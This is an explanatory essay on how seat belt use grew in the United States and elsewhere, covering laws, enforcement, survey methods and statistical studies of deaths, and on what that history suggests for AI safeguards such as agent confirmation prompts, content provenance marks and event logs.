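# How Seat Belts and Other Safety Features Became Routine, and What That Suggests for AI Safeguards

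## What it takes for a safety feature to become routine

Seat belts reduce contact with the steering wheel, windshield and other parts of the interior in a crash, and they prevent ejection from the car, according to the Transportation Research Board, a US research body that studied belt technology at the request of Congress. Federal rules have required belts in every new American car since January 1, 1968. But *Seat belts*, Kidd's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, puts front-seat use at only 14 percent in 1983 (the Transportation Research Board gives the same figure for 1984). By 2025 it had reached 91.3 percent, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars.

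Laws, fines, publicity, warning devices and a long fight with carmakers all fell between those dates, and it is not obvious which of them made wearing a seat belt routine. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers are supplying safeguards that depend on people's habits. Some AI systems ask a person for approval before they act, some mark pictures and text to show where the content came from, and some keep automatic records of what they did. As with the belt in 1968, supplying these features does not by itself make their use routine.

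### Fitting, use and effect

Adoption has three stages: fitting, when the feature is present; use, when people use it as intended; and effect, when it reduces harm.

A 1971 survey in the Australian state of Victoria shows how the stages combine. D. C. Andreassend, chief engineer of the state's road safety authority, sent observers to check cars for three-point belts, which cross both chest and hips. *Compulsory Wearing of Seat Belts* (McLean, 1973) reprints the results. In Melbourne, 73.1 percent of cars had the belts, and 75 percent of drivers in those cars wore them. Multiplying the two shows that 54.8 percent of all drivers had a belt on.

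Andreassend then calculated the third stage. Crash records from 1968 and 1969 suggested that wearing a three-point belt cut driver casualties by about 27.5 percent. Across the whole state, including country roads, the fitting rate was 0.704 and the wearing rate was 0.713. The expected fall in driver casualties was therefore 0.275 × 0.704 × 0.713, or 13.8 percent, about half of what it would have been if every car had belts and every driver wore them.

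Drivers can wear a seat belt without using it as intended. Andreassend's interviewers also checked how drivers wore their belts, and found that only 13.5 percent of wearers had them correctly adjusted. The rest had loose or twisted belts, or buckles in the wrong place. Official counts can't be this strict. NHTSA counts a person as belted if a shoulder belt appears to lie across the front of the body, even if the belt is slack.

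### Laws for makers, laws for users

A maker mandate is a law that requires manufacturers to supply a feature, while a user mandate requires people to use it. Wisconsin passed a pure maker mandate in 1961. New cars in the state had to have front seat belts, but nobody had to wear them (AAA Northeast, *A Seat Belt History Timeline*). According to White (1983), in the US Supreme Court opinion *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, the first federal standard also "simply required the installation of seatbelts", and regulators soon judged belt use too low to reduce injuries to an acceptable level.

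A requirement for users to wear seat belts depends on a requirement for manufacturers to install them, since people can't wear belts their cars don't have. Victoria's law on wearing seat belts made this link explicit by applying only to people in seats that had belts. It required the belt to be "properly adjusted and securely fastened".

User mandates also need enforcement, and American states enforce seat belt laws in two ways. Under primary enforcement, police may stop and fine a driver just for being unbelted. Under secondary enforcement, they may fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, such as an expired license tag. According to NHTSA, 35 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws as of May 31, 2025. New Hampshire let adults ride unbelted, and the remaining states had secondary laws.

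A passive restraint protects a car's occupants in a crash without any action on their part, which avoids the problem of persuading them to use it. White describes the two types that emerged. An air bag sits folded in the dashboard and steering column until a sensor detects a sharp enough deceleration, then inflates and quickly deflates. An automatic belt stays attached to the inside of the door and moves into place by itself. A passive restraint removes the second of the three stages, because a working air bag is in use as soon as it is in the car. An automatic belt removes that stage only while the owner leaves it attached, because an owner who can unhook it can choose not to use it.

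By contrast, an interlock makes the choice hard to avoid. It stops a machine from working until someone takes a safety step, such as a car that won't start until the driver buckles up.

### A short timeline of the seat belt

- 1959: Volvo introduces the three-point belt of its engineer Nils Bohlin in two models on the Nordic markets. The design holds the chest and the hips, and a person can fasten it with one hand. Volvo says that it opened the patent to all carmakers immediately, and that its customers were sceptical at first.
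- 1961: Wisconsin requires belts in the front seats of new cars.
- 1966: The US Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which authorises national safety standards and creates the agency that becomes NHTSA.
- January 1, 1968: The federal belt requirement takes effect. New cars must have lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats and lap belts elsewhere. The rule leaves the design open, and many makers install separate lap and shoulder straps. A 1973 upgrade requires three-point belts in front.
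- December 22, 1970: Victoria's wearing law takes effect, a date that carsales' *Buckled to the history of seatbelts* records. Andreassend called it the first such law in the "motorised world", having heard that Malawi had acted earlier. The state allowed a month of public education before police began to enforce it. The rest of Australia had followed by January 1, 1972.
- July 12, 1984: New York adopts the first American wearing law. It covers front-seat occupants and children under ten, as Archer (2023), in *New York State Imposes the First Mandatory Seat-Belt Law*, sets out. Enforcement begins on January 1, 1985, with fines of up to $50. The first citation goes to a Vermont woman on her way home from a New Year's party, at ten past midnight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).
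- 1992: By this year 42 states and the District of Columbia have wearing laws.
- 2025: About nine in ten American front-seat occupants wear a belt.

### How the three AI safeguards work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent confirmation is a request for a person to approve one of those actions before it happens. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, is a convenient example because its documentation is detailed.

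When the AI model proposes a command, such as one that runs a project's tests, the software around the model first checks it against rules that forbid commands, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow commands. Anthropic notes that this software, not the model, enforces the rules, so instructions to the model cannot change what the software permits. If the command needs approval, work pauses and the screen shows the command with a short description. The person can approve it, approve it and turn off prompts for commands of that kind, or reject it. Some prompts also offer a switch to an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts acceptable actions from unacceptable ones) reviews actions in the person's place.

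When a user gives the second kind of yes to a command, Claude Code saves it as a rule that applies to later sessions on the same project. Many commands that only read files never produce a prompt. One mode skips prompts altogether, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

In an everyday case, someone asks an agent to buy groceries. The agent fills a basket on the shop's website, then stops before paying and shows the order. The person notices the price of the eggs and refuses. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a real purchase that went wrong, in which Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, spent $31 on a dozen eggs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the announcement of a later product, promised that the agent would ask permission before any action "of consequence". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, also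 describes a "watch mode" for certain sites, where the user has to supervise the agent as it works.

For confirmations, fitting means that the prompt appears, and use means that the person reads it and makes a decision rather than just pressing a key. Developers worry that use will suffer from approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they must approve many prompts, most of them for harmless actions. Effect means fewer harmful actions.

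Content provenance is information about who or what made a piece of content and how it was changed. Two techniques carry this information. The first is signed metadata, a record that travels with the file. The main open standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a statement of what it did and computes a fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. It then binds the statement and fingerprint together with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The result is called a manifest, and later editing programs can add to the history. According to C2PA (2026), the current version lets viewers see details such as resizing, markup and redactions, and now also covers live video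 and plain text documents.

When someone posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded street with a credential attached, a suspicious reader can click on the credential. The reader's software then recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature and displays the name of the generator. A valid signature shows who signed the credential and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the signer told the truth. If someone takes a screenshot of the picture, the new file has no credential.

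A watermark, the second technique, is a signal embedded in the content itself that software can detect. An image generator can shift the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A text generator can favor certain words over others that would work equally well. Detection software then estimates how likely it is that the pattern is present. The screenshot of the flooded street may still carry a watermark, because the pattern is in the pixels. A watermark usually holds much less information than a manifest, often little more than which generator made the content.

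With both techniques, the safeguard is fitted when the content carries the mark. Using it involves more people than using a seat belt, because websites have to preserve and display the mark, and viewers have to look at it and understand it. For the mark to have an effect, fewer people would have to mistake the origin of what they see.

An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did. The developer decides which events to record. Each time one occurs, the software adds a line with the time, the input or a reference to it, the output, and often the version of the system and the person in charge. The operator stores the lines for a set period, ideally in a form that nobody can edit unnoticed, so that people can search them much later when they have a question.

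If an employer uses AI to rank job applications and a rejected applicant complains, the employer can check the log to see when the system scored the application, what score it gave, and whether a recruiter opened the file before the rejection went out. Without the log, the employer can offer only recollections. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, though a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed several of the Act's deadlines. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

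A log is fitted when the system keeps records, and used when someone reads them. Because a log can't stop harm as it happens, it has an effect only if the reader then corrects a fault, compensates a victim or deters the next careless operator.

### Who acts, who pays, who benefits and who can see

| Feature | Who must act | Who pays | Who benefits | Who can see whether it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
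| Seat belt | Carmaker, once; each occupant, on every trip | Carmaker and buyer; the wearer, in comfort | Mostly the wearer; also others in the car | Anyone at the roadside in daylight |
| Agent confirmation | Developer; the user, at every prompt | Developer; the user, in time and interruptions | The user, and anyone the action could harm | The developer can record answers, but not attention |
| Provenance mark | Maker of the camera or generator; websites; viewers | Toolmakers and websites | Viewers, and people whom a fake could hurt | Anyone with checking software for signed metadata; often only those with the detector for a watermark |
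| Event log | Provider, deployer and a later reader | Provider and deployer | People whom the system affects; investigators | Provider and deployer; outsiders only with access |

Seat belts have an advantage because they chiefly protect the person who wears them. A lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45 percent, according to Kidd. Belts also protect other people in the car. In a frontal crash, a belted driver's risk of death is 137 percent higher if the passenger behind is unbelted than if that passenger is belted. Still, even a selfish driver has reason enough to wear a belt. A website that preserves provenance marks or a company that keeps good logs does so mainly for the benefit of others. Confirmations are more like seat belts, at least when the agent is spending the user's own money.

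The difference in the last column affects enforcement, because a police officer can see a missing shoulder belt through a window, but an inspector can't tell from a recorded "yes" whether the person had read the prompt.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these features with very different methods, few of which cover all three stages. Roadside counts measure use directly. NHTSA's trained observers stand beside randomly selected roads, or ride in expressway traffic, and record what they see without stopping anyone. Their counts show how use has changed over decades but cannot by themselves explain why, and they cover only 7 a.m. to 6 p.m.

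Comparisons between states give stronger evidence about cause. American states passed and strengthened their belt laws at different times, so a researcher can check whether use rose in the states that changed their law but not in the others. However, because states choose their laws, one that adopts a strict law may already have more cautious drivers, or may start a publicity campaign in the same month. Trials address this problem by having the researcher decide, ideally at random, who gets a reminder, a message or an interlock. They give the strongest evidence about cause, but usually for small groups over short periods.

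Surveys record opinions and reasons that observers can't see, but they are much less reliable on behaviour, especially illegal behaviour. Andreassend spoke of a "lie factor" in reported belt use. After Victoria's law came in, accident reports showed 93.4 percent of drivers with fitted belts wearing them, while Andreassend's observers had counted 75 percent in Melbourne and 64 percent in the country.

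Archives show who wanted a rule, who resisted it and what arguments they used. The record is long. White counted roughly 60 rulemaking notices on the American passive restraint requirement alone by 1983. These documents reveal strategy and timing, but the argument in a company's filing is not always its real reason for supporting or opposing a rule.

For AI safeguards, the nearest equivalent of a roadside count is usage data, which software collects as people work, including how often and how quickly they approve prompts. Most of this data comes from the companies that sell the product. A fast approval may reflect inattention or an easy decision, and researchers can distinguish the two by placing a harmful request among harmless ones and seeing who catches it. To audit provenance marks, a researcher can post marked files on a website, download them again, and check whether the marks survived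 and whether the site showed viewers a label. Such an audit does not measure what viewers believed. Evidence on event logs has to come partly from recorders in other machines, where investigators have had longer to learn whether anyone reads the records.

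## Roadside counts of seat belt use since the 1980s

The 14 percent figure for 1983 comes from a count of drivers stopped at red lights in 19 American cities between November 1982 and December 1983. Perkins, Cynecki and Goryl (1984) reported the results in *Restraint System Usage in the Traffic Population*. At each site, an observer stood at the curb for an hour and a half and looked into the second car to stop in the nearest lane, then the third and fourth if there was time. The count excluded trucks and taxis. Of 146,305 drivers, 14.0 percent wore a belt, counting those who wore only a lap belt.

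The survey's planners chose the cities deliberately, to track a long-term trend cheaply, and Perkins and colleagues cautioned that the cities were not a nationally representative sample. Belt use ranged from 5.6 percent in Fargo and Moorhead to 25.6 percent in Seattle, so a different list of cities could have changed the average by several percentage points. The average also counted every driver equally, so San Diego (11,048 drivers) had more weight than New York (7,277).

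### The national survey

Since 1994 the national figure has come from the National Occupant Protection Use Survey (NOPUS), which selects its sites randomly. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2024* (2025) describes how statisticians chose the current sample. They divided most of the country into 1,588 areas, each a county or a group of counties, and randomly selected 60, with busier areas more likely to be chosen. They then randomly selected stretches of road within those 60 areas. Forty-one of the areas had also been in the previous sample, which makes the new figures easier to compare with the old.

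In June 2025 observers recorded 143,212 drivers and front passengers at 1,624 sites. From these counts, NHTSA estimated that 91.3 percent wore seat belts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 89.2 to 93.0. A simple random sample of the same number of people from the whole country would have had a margin of about 0.15 points either way. The actual margin is about 13 times wider because people on the same roads tend to behave alike. Year-to-year changes of less than a point therefore mean very little.

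### Nights, back seats and the month of June

NOPUS observers count just after Click It or Ticket, a yearly campaign of advertised ticketing, so they might catch belt use at its annual peak. New Mexico's observers count both before and after the campaign, which makes it possible to check for this. Safer New Mexico Now's *2024 New Mexico Occupant Seat Belt Observation Study* (2024) reports belt use of 92.4 percent in April and 93.6 percent in June, a difference within sampling error, so the timing made little difference, at least in that state and year.

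Night driving is a bigger gap in the counts. New Mexico also sends out pairs of observers between 8:45 p.m. and 2 a.m., with night vision equipment where the street lighting is poor. In July 2024 they found 86.7 percent of front-seat occupants belted, seven points below the comparable daytime figure. Some of that difference may come from the sites, because the two counts used different roads. But *Daytime and Nighttime Seat Belt Use by Fatally Injured Passenger Vehicle Occupants* (Tison, Williams and Chaudhary, 2010) listed nine earlier comparisons, and use was lower at night in all of them, by 1 to 14 points.

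Leaving out nighttime trips hardly changes the national average for belt use. Only 6.2 percent of daily trips took place between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., according to a 2001–2002 travel survey that Tison and colleagues cite, so a seven-point shortfall in belt use during those hours would lower the all-day figure by less than half a point. But the same hours accounted for 31 percent of deaths in passenger vehicles from 1998 to 2007, so daytime counts are a poor guide to belt use on many of the trips in which people die.

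In one study in the review, the same teenagers wore belts almost as often when driving to a football game at night as when driving to school in the morning. About 19 percent wore one only in the morning, and 16 percent only at night. Alcohol seems to matter more than the same people behaving differently after dark. Among drivers who died with a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit of 0.08, about 28 percent had worn belts by day and 26 percent by night, but many more such drivers are on the road at night.

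The headline figure also covers only the front seats. Observers record rear-seat use by looking into cars stopped at intersections, and NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 84.0 percent. The estimates for smaller groups are unreliable. Reported rear-seat use in the West rose from 83.6 percent in 2024 to 97.1 percent in 2025, and it is hard to believe that habits changed that much in one year.

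### What people say and what observers see

Americans used to tell interviewers that they wore seat belts much more often than they did. *State-level seat belt use in the United States, 2011–2016*, by Shakya, Shults and colleagues, cites a 1989 comparison that found self-reports 20 to 100 percent too high and recommended subtracting about 12 percentage points from them. By 2016 self-reported use was lower than observed use, with 87 percent of adults in a national telephone survey saying they wore a belt and roadside observers counting 90 percent.

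Much of this reversal probably arises because Shakya and colleagues counted people as belt wearers only if they answered "always". A driver who skips the belt on one trip in ten is left out of that total, but a roadside observer would record that driver as belted nine times out of ten. The telephone survey may also reach rural people better than roadside counts do. Some of the largest differences were in the upper Midwest, including South Dakota, where 64 percent reported always wearing a belt and observers recorded 74 percent as belted.

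A follow-up question can correct most of the exaggeration in drivers' reports of their own belt use. Block (2000) reported in *1998 Motor Vehicle Occupant Safety Survey*, an analysis for NHTSA, that 79 percent of drivers claimed to use their belt "all the time". When the interviewer then asked when they had last driven without it, 10 percent of those drivers admitted a lapse within the past day or week. Removing them leaves about 71 percent, which Block found almost exactly matched the roadside count from about the same time.

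### The curve in three periods

*The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (National Academies, 2007) divides the rise in American seat belt use into a period when use was voluntary, a period when states passed their first belt laws, and a period when states strengthened those laws and enforced them heavily.

While seat belt use was voluntary, it barely changed and may have fallen at times. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reported that in a federal count in 11 cities, 29.2 percent of drivers in 1974-model cars wore belts, compared with only 19.8 percent in 1977 models. The 1974 cars were built with ignition interlocks. The 19-city counts from 1978 to 1983 showed no clear trend, although use was highest in 1983.

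The second period began with New York's law of 1984. Belt use among drivers rose from 11 percent in 1980 to 49 percent in 1990, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures quoted in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Nearly all of that rise must have come after 1983, when the 19-city figure was still 14 percent.

In the third period, from January 1993 to January 2007, 17 states and the District of Columbia moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Many states also adopted high-visibility enforcement, short bursts of ticketing with heavy advertising. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection* puts belt use at 58 percent in 1994, 67 percent in 1999 and 79 percent in 2003. NHTSA reports that use reached 85.1 percent in 2010 and 90.7 percent in 2019. It has stayed between 90 and 92 percent since.

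Although the national rate has been flat, seat belt use has fallen in some states. Michigan reached 97.9 percent in 2009, but its yearly figures from 2014 to 2023 were between 92.4 and 94.5 percent, and Daily Press' *Michigan seat belt use rate fell again in 2024* (2024) reported a further decline. Across the Midwest, NHTSA found that use fell from 91.7 percent in 2024 to 88.1 percent in 2025. That change passes the usual test of statistical significance, but NHTSA ran the test on 28 overlapping groups, and one or two would be expected to pass by chance.

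### How fast did use grow?

Growth in seat belt use looks slow in percentage points when use is already high, since a country at 91 percent has only nine points left to gain. Log-odds are a fairer measure. If p is the share of people wearing belts, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of belted people for each unbelted one, and the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). When log-odds grow at a steady rate, p follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle.

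Seat belt use rose from 14 percent in 1983 to 79 percent in 2003 and 91.3 percent in 2025. The log-odds of use rose from ln(0.14/0.86), or −1.815, to 1.325 and then 2.351. They grew by about 0.157 a year over the first two decades and about 0.047 a year after that, which means the odds of wearing a belt rose by 17 percent a year and then by just under 5 percent. Had the earlier pace continued, use would have been about 99 percent by 2025.

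The three figures come from different kinds of surveys. The 1983 survey covered drivers of cars in selected cities and counted lap belts as use. The 2003 survey covered drivers and front passengers nationwide, included pickups and vans, and counted only shoulder belts. By 2025 NHTSA had redrawn the sample. These differences affect the exact rates but can't account for the slowdown. If the true national figure in 1983 had been 20 percent, the first rate would still be 0.136, while the top of the 2025 confidence interval gives a second rate of only 0.057.

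Shorter intervals show where the growth came:

| Years | Belt use | Yearly growth in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1990 | 14% to 49% | 0.25 |
| 1990–1994 | 49% to 58% | 0.09 |
| 1994–1999 | 58% to 67% | 0.08 |
| 1999–2003 | 67% to 79% | 0.15 |
| 2003–2010 | 79% to 85.1% | 0.06 |
| 2010–2019 | 85.1% to 90.7% | 0.06 |
| 2019–2025 | 90.7% to 91.3% | 0.01 |

Seat belt use rose quickly in two periods and more slowly between them, a pattern that the average of 0.157 does not show. The first rapid rise coincided with the first laws, and the second came in the middle of the enforcement period, several years after states began to strengthen their laws. The row for 1990 to 1994 is the least reliable because the figures on either side of it come from different surveys.

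### The last non-users

In 2024, 91.2 percent of front-seat occupants wore seat belts and 8.8 percent did not. Unbelted people made up 39.7 percent of the front-seat occupants who died in daytime crashes, according to NHTSA. Dividing each group's share of deaths by its share of traffic gives 4.51 for unbelted people (39.7/8.8) and 0.66 for belted people (60.3/91.2), so an unbelted person's death rate was about 6.8 times a belted person's.

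The belt itself accounts for only part of this. If it cuts the risk of death by 45 percent, going without one multiplies the risk by 1/0.55, or 1.8. That leaves a factor of about 3.8 for other differences between the two groups, such as how fast they drive, how much they drink and which roads they use. The 45 percent applies to cars. Kidd notes that a belt cuts the risk by 60 percent in SUVs, vans and pickups, which would reduce the remaining factor to 2.7. The factor for a mixed fleet lies between the two. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since the confidence interval for belt use in 2024 is consistent with an overall ratio from 5.3 to 8.6.

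Other evidence supports the idea that people who don't wear belts are riskier drivers. Tison and colleagues found that, among drivers who died in daytime crashes between 2005 and 2007, 53 percent of those with clean records had worn belts, compared with 38 percent of those with earlier crashes or violations. Block also found that not wearing a belt was more common among people who reported riskier drinking and speeding.

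The imbalance has grown as belt use has spread. In 2012, unbelted people were 13.9 percent of front-seat occupants but 41.0 percent of daytime deaths. The same calculation gives a ratio of 4.3 for that year, or about 2.4 after accounting for the protection belts provide. The unbelted share of traffic then fell by more than a third, while their share of deaths hardly changed. A likely reason is that cautious people were the first to buckle up, so those who remain unbelted are increasingly the drivers most likely to crash.

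This also means that a small gap in use can still lead to many deaths. If everyone who died unbelted in the daytime in 2024 had worn a belt and driven exactly as before, a 45 percent reduction in risk would have prevented about 18 percent of all daytime deaths that year.

### Earlier rises abroad

Seat belt use rose earlier in Canada than in the United States. In 1978, when American use was still below 14 percent, observers in Toronto, Ottawa, Windsor and Vancouver, which all had belt laws by then, found 49 percent of people belted by day, according to counts that Tison and colleagues collected. Studies published in 1988 and 1991 put daytime use at 86 percent in Halifax and 82 percent in Ottawa, while American use was about half. These counts come from scattered cities, but they suggest that Canadian use followed a similar curve to American use about a decade earlier. In Melbourne, more than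 half of people were already wearing belts in 1971.

Seat belt use is much higher in some regions than in others. *The prevalence of seat belt use among drivers and passengers*, a review pooling studies from many countries, estimates that 84 percent of drivers wear belts in Western Europe and 38 percent in Asia.

### How long new equipment takes to reach old cars

A rule for new cars changes the cars on the road only as owners replace old ones. Perkins and colleagues had state motor vehicle departments look up the license plates that observers noted between November 1982 and April 1983, and obtained the model year of 39,411 cars. Their figures show how far a rule for new cars would have spread by that winter, depending on when it began:

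| First model year under the rule | Time since those cars went on sale | Share of cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 3½ years | 37% |
| 1978 | About 5½ years | 60% |
| 1974 | About 9½ years | 87% |

The last row reflects a real change. Front seats had combined lap and shoulder belts starting with the 1974 models, but more than nine years later one in eight cars in the sample still had the older separate straps. This figure understates the delay because the lookup could not identify cars built before 1967.

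Newer safety features will also take years to spread through the cars on the road. Kidd reports that from September 2028 a federal standard will require new cars to have warnings that continue indefinitely when a front passenger is unbelted. If owners replaced cars at the pace of the early 1980s, about one car in eight would still lack these warnings in 2038.

Few Americans wore seat belts in 1983, although carmakers had been fitting them under federal rules for 15 years. Nearly every car whose age the researchers could identify had belts, so the slow replacement of older cars does not explain the low use. Drivers with the more convenient combined belts wore them only slightly more often than drivers with separate straps (14.2 percent versus 11.6 percent).

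### Several explanations for one curve

Belt use rose from 75 to 79 percent in 2003, the largest gain since NOPUS began. Glassbrenner (2003), in *Safety Belt Use in 2003*, took this as a sign that Click It or Ticket had been "a huge success". That may well be right, but the same presentation lists changes in how observers worked that year. More of them used handheld computers instead of clickers and paper forms, and they counted interstate traffic on the interstate itself instead of at exit ramps. Glassbrenner did not expect to know the effect of these changes until 2004.

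Changes in seat belt laws match the three periods of growth only loosely. The National Academies list six jurisdictions that moved to primary enforcement between 1995 and 1998, when belt use grew slowly, and six more between 1999 and 2003, when it grew nearly twice as fast. Larger states changing their laws, tougher enforcement or the new counting methods could each explain the difference, and the national curve is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

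Habit could also have raised belt use. Block found that in 1998, 63 percent of people aged 16 to 24 agreed that they wore a belt out of habit because their parents had insisted on it, compared with 23 percent of those aged 35 to 44. As people with that upbringing replaced older drivers, national use would have kept rising for years, even without new laws or campaigns.

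## Comparisons between states: belt laws, police enforcement and fines

Comparing states can help separate the effect of belt laws from other possible causes of changes in belt use. New York's law took effect in December 1984 and Maine's in December 1995. During the eleven years between, drivers in both states saw the same national advertising and could buy the same new cars, so the law is one of the few things that could have changed belt use in New York but not in Maine.

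### How difference-in-differences works

Researchers measure the change in outcomes in states that changed their law and subtract the change over the same years in states that did not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national campaign.

Insurance Journal (2005) reported a study of states that upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. In 1989, before any upgrade, about 20 percent of drivers killed in crashes had been wearing belts, both in the states that later upgraded and in those that kept secondary laws. By 2003 the figure was 47 percent in the upgrade states and 36 percent in the others. The upgrade states gained 27 points and the others gained 16, so the estimated effect of upgrading was 11 points.

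Those two groups happened to start at the same level, but states usually don't, so comparing them at a single moment can mislead. From 2000 to 2004, states without primary enforcement had 1.21 deaths per 100 million miles traveled and states with it had 1.03, according to Business Fleet. The laws could explain that 17 percent gap, but so could rural roads, older cars or more drinking.

To handle many states and years at once, researchers fit an equation of this form:

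belt use in state s and year t = αₛ + τₜ + β × (law in force) + other measured factors

The state constant αₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, such as climate, and the year constant τₜ accounts for national changes. The coefficient β then measures the effect of the law.

Including the state constants can reverse a result. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that higher belt use went with more deaths per mile when they left the constants out, but with fewer when they included them. A likely reason is that people are more willing to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

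### What could bias the comparison

The method assumes that without the new law, both groups of states would have followed parallel trends. This assumption would fail if legislators passed belt laws because deaths were rising. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign that trends in deaths predicted when a state would pass a law. They argue that crowded legislative calendars and governors' priorities mostly determined the timing.

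A safety campaign that starts alongside a new law could also distort the result. Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988) compared the first eight states with belt laws to neighboring states without them, and found that front-seat deaths per mile fell by 8.7 percent. As a check, they looked at deaths among rear-seat passengers and people outside cars, which did not change. Slower or more sober driving would have protected these people too, so belts are the better explanation.

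The figures for belt use can also be wrong. States do their own roadside counts, and some federal money has depended on the results, which gives officials a reason to report high numbers. Cohen and Einav repeated their analysis with answers from a national telephone survey and got similar results.

Economists only recently recognised a subtler problem. When states pass laws at different times, the standard equation partly compares a state that has just passed a law with states that passed theirs years earlier. If a law's effect grows with time, deaths in the states with older laws are still falling, which makes the new law look less effective than it is. Newer methods avoid this by choosing the comparison states more carefully.

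### What the laws did to belt use

Cohen and Einav collected data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, with roadside counts of belt use for 556 of the 765 combinations of state and year. They estimated that a secondary law raised belt use by 11 percentage points, a primary law by 22, and an upgrade from secondary to primary by 13.5. States that started with a secondary law and later upgraded therefore ended up with about the same total gain as those that began with a primary law.

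The effect came at once and did not depend on how long the law had been in force. New York's early experience looks a little different. *Seat Belt Use*, an article from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that use there rose from 16 percent before the law to 57 percent three months after it took effect. It then slipped to 46 percent after nine months, though most of the gain remained.

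The best evidence that belt laws increase belt use may come from Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon, which each passed a belt law, repealed it and later reinstated it. Cohen and Einav had only a little data on these episodes, but belt use dropped sharply after the repeals and rose again as soon as the laws returned. A slow change in habits or attitudes would not produce this pattern. The drop after repeal also suggests that a year or two under a belt law was too short to create a habit that would last without it.

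### What the laws did to deaths

To estimate how belt use affects deaths, Cohen and Einav used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws had produced. This technique, called instrumental variables, keeps the result from being distorted when dangerous conditions lead people to buckle up. They estimated that each additional percentage point of national belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68 to 90 percent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives, compared with the 5,536 that the federal government expected.

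Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data on deaths to 2019, by which time 21 more states had upgraded their laws. They used both the standard equation and a newer method that compares each state with states that never adopted the same kind of law. The table shows their estimates divided by the average death rate before each change. The figures for belt use are from Cohen and Einav.

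| Type of law | Belt use | Occupant deaths per mile, 1983–1997 | 1983–2019, standard method | 1983–2019, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary from the start | +22 points | −5.4% | −9.0% | −7.2% |
| Secondary | +11 points | −3.3% | −3.8% | −1.4% |
| Upgrade from secondary to primary | +13.5 points | −0.5% | −1.2% | +2.3% |

The result for primary laws is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in every column. Anderson and colleagues also tracked deaths year by year in a version of the analysis that combined all primary laws, including upgrades. Before states adopted a primary law, their deaths followed the same trend as deaths elsewhere. Deaths were then about 5 percent lower in the year the law took effect and 8 to 9 percent lower after four or more years.

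Secondary laws are harder to judge, since their estimated effect shrinks to almost nothing under the newer method. The choice of comparison states may partly explain this. Only nine states never had a secondary law, and eight of those had adopted primary laws, so deaths there were probably falling too. But Anderson and colleagues also analyzed shorter periods, in which they could use states with no belt law yet as the comparison, and the estimated effect was still under 2 percent. A secondary law probably saves some lives, but we can't tell from this evidence how many.

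### Why upgrades seem to add belts without saving lives

The last row of the table is puzzling because Anderson and colleagues found no clear fall in deaths after upgrades in their main model, even though upgrades raised belt use by more than 10 percentage points and belts prevent deaths.

Part of the answer is that the expected fall is small. In Cohen and Einav's data, average use was 63 percent just before an upgrade and 73 percent just after. They estimated that a 1 percent relative increase in use lowers occupant deaths by 0.13 percent, and Anderson and colleagues estimated 0.23 percent with the longer data. The expected fall is therefore between 0.13 × ln(73/63) and 0.23 × ln(73/63), or about 2 to 3 percent. State death rates are too noisy to distinguish a 2 percent fall from no change. The standard estimate in the table has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly a 3 percent fall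 to a 1 percent rise, and the interval for the newer method is far wider.

This still leaves a puzzle, because 2 to 3 percent is itself low. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45 percent and everyone is equally likely to crash, raising belt use from 63 to 73 percent should prevent 6 percent of deaths. The last non-users are riskier drivers than average, so getting them to wear belts should prevent even more. Cohen and Einav tested whether gains in belt use save more lives when use is already high, and found no evidence that they do.

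The two findings fit together if upgrades mainly persuade the more careful of the unbelted. *Strategies to Increase Seat Belt Use* (Nichols, Tippetts and colleagues, 2010), an analysis for NHTSA, offers some support for this. It measured how much the odds of wearing a belt had risen since a baseline period. Between 1997 and 2002, primary laws were associated with an additional 26 percent rise in the odds among people on the road, but only 18 percent among people killed in crashes. In the following years, the figures were 20 and 8 percent. However, the level of belt use was higher in primary states by about 9 percentage points among people killed and 10 to 12 points among people on the road, which suggests that risky drivers responded almost as much as others.

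The estimates also depend on how researchers code the laws. In their main model, Anderson and colleagues treated an upgrade as a separate event on top of the existing secondary law. In an alternative version, they recorded only which type of law was in force each year. In that version, primary laws were associated with about 7 percent fewer deaths, and secondary laws with 3 to 4 percent fewer. The difference between the two coefficients is again 2 to 3 percent of deaths. But this version pools upgraded states with those that had primary laws from the start, so it can't isolate the effect of an upgrade.

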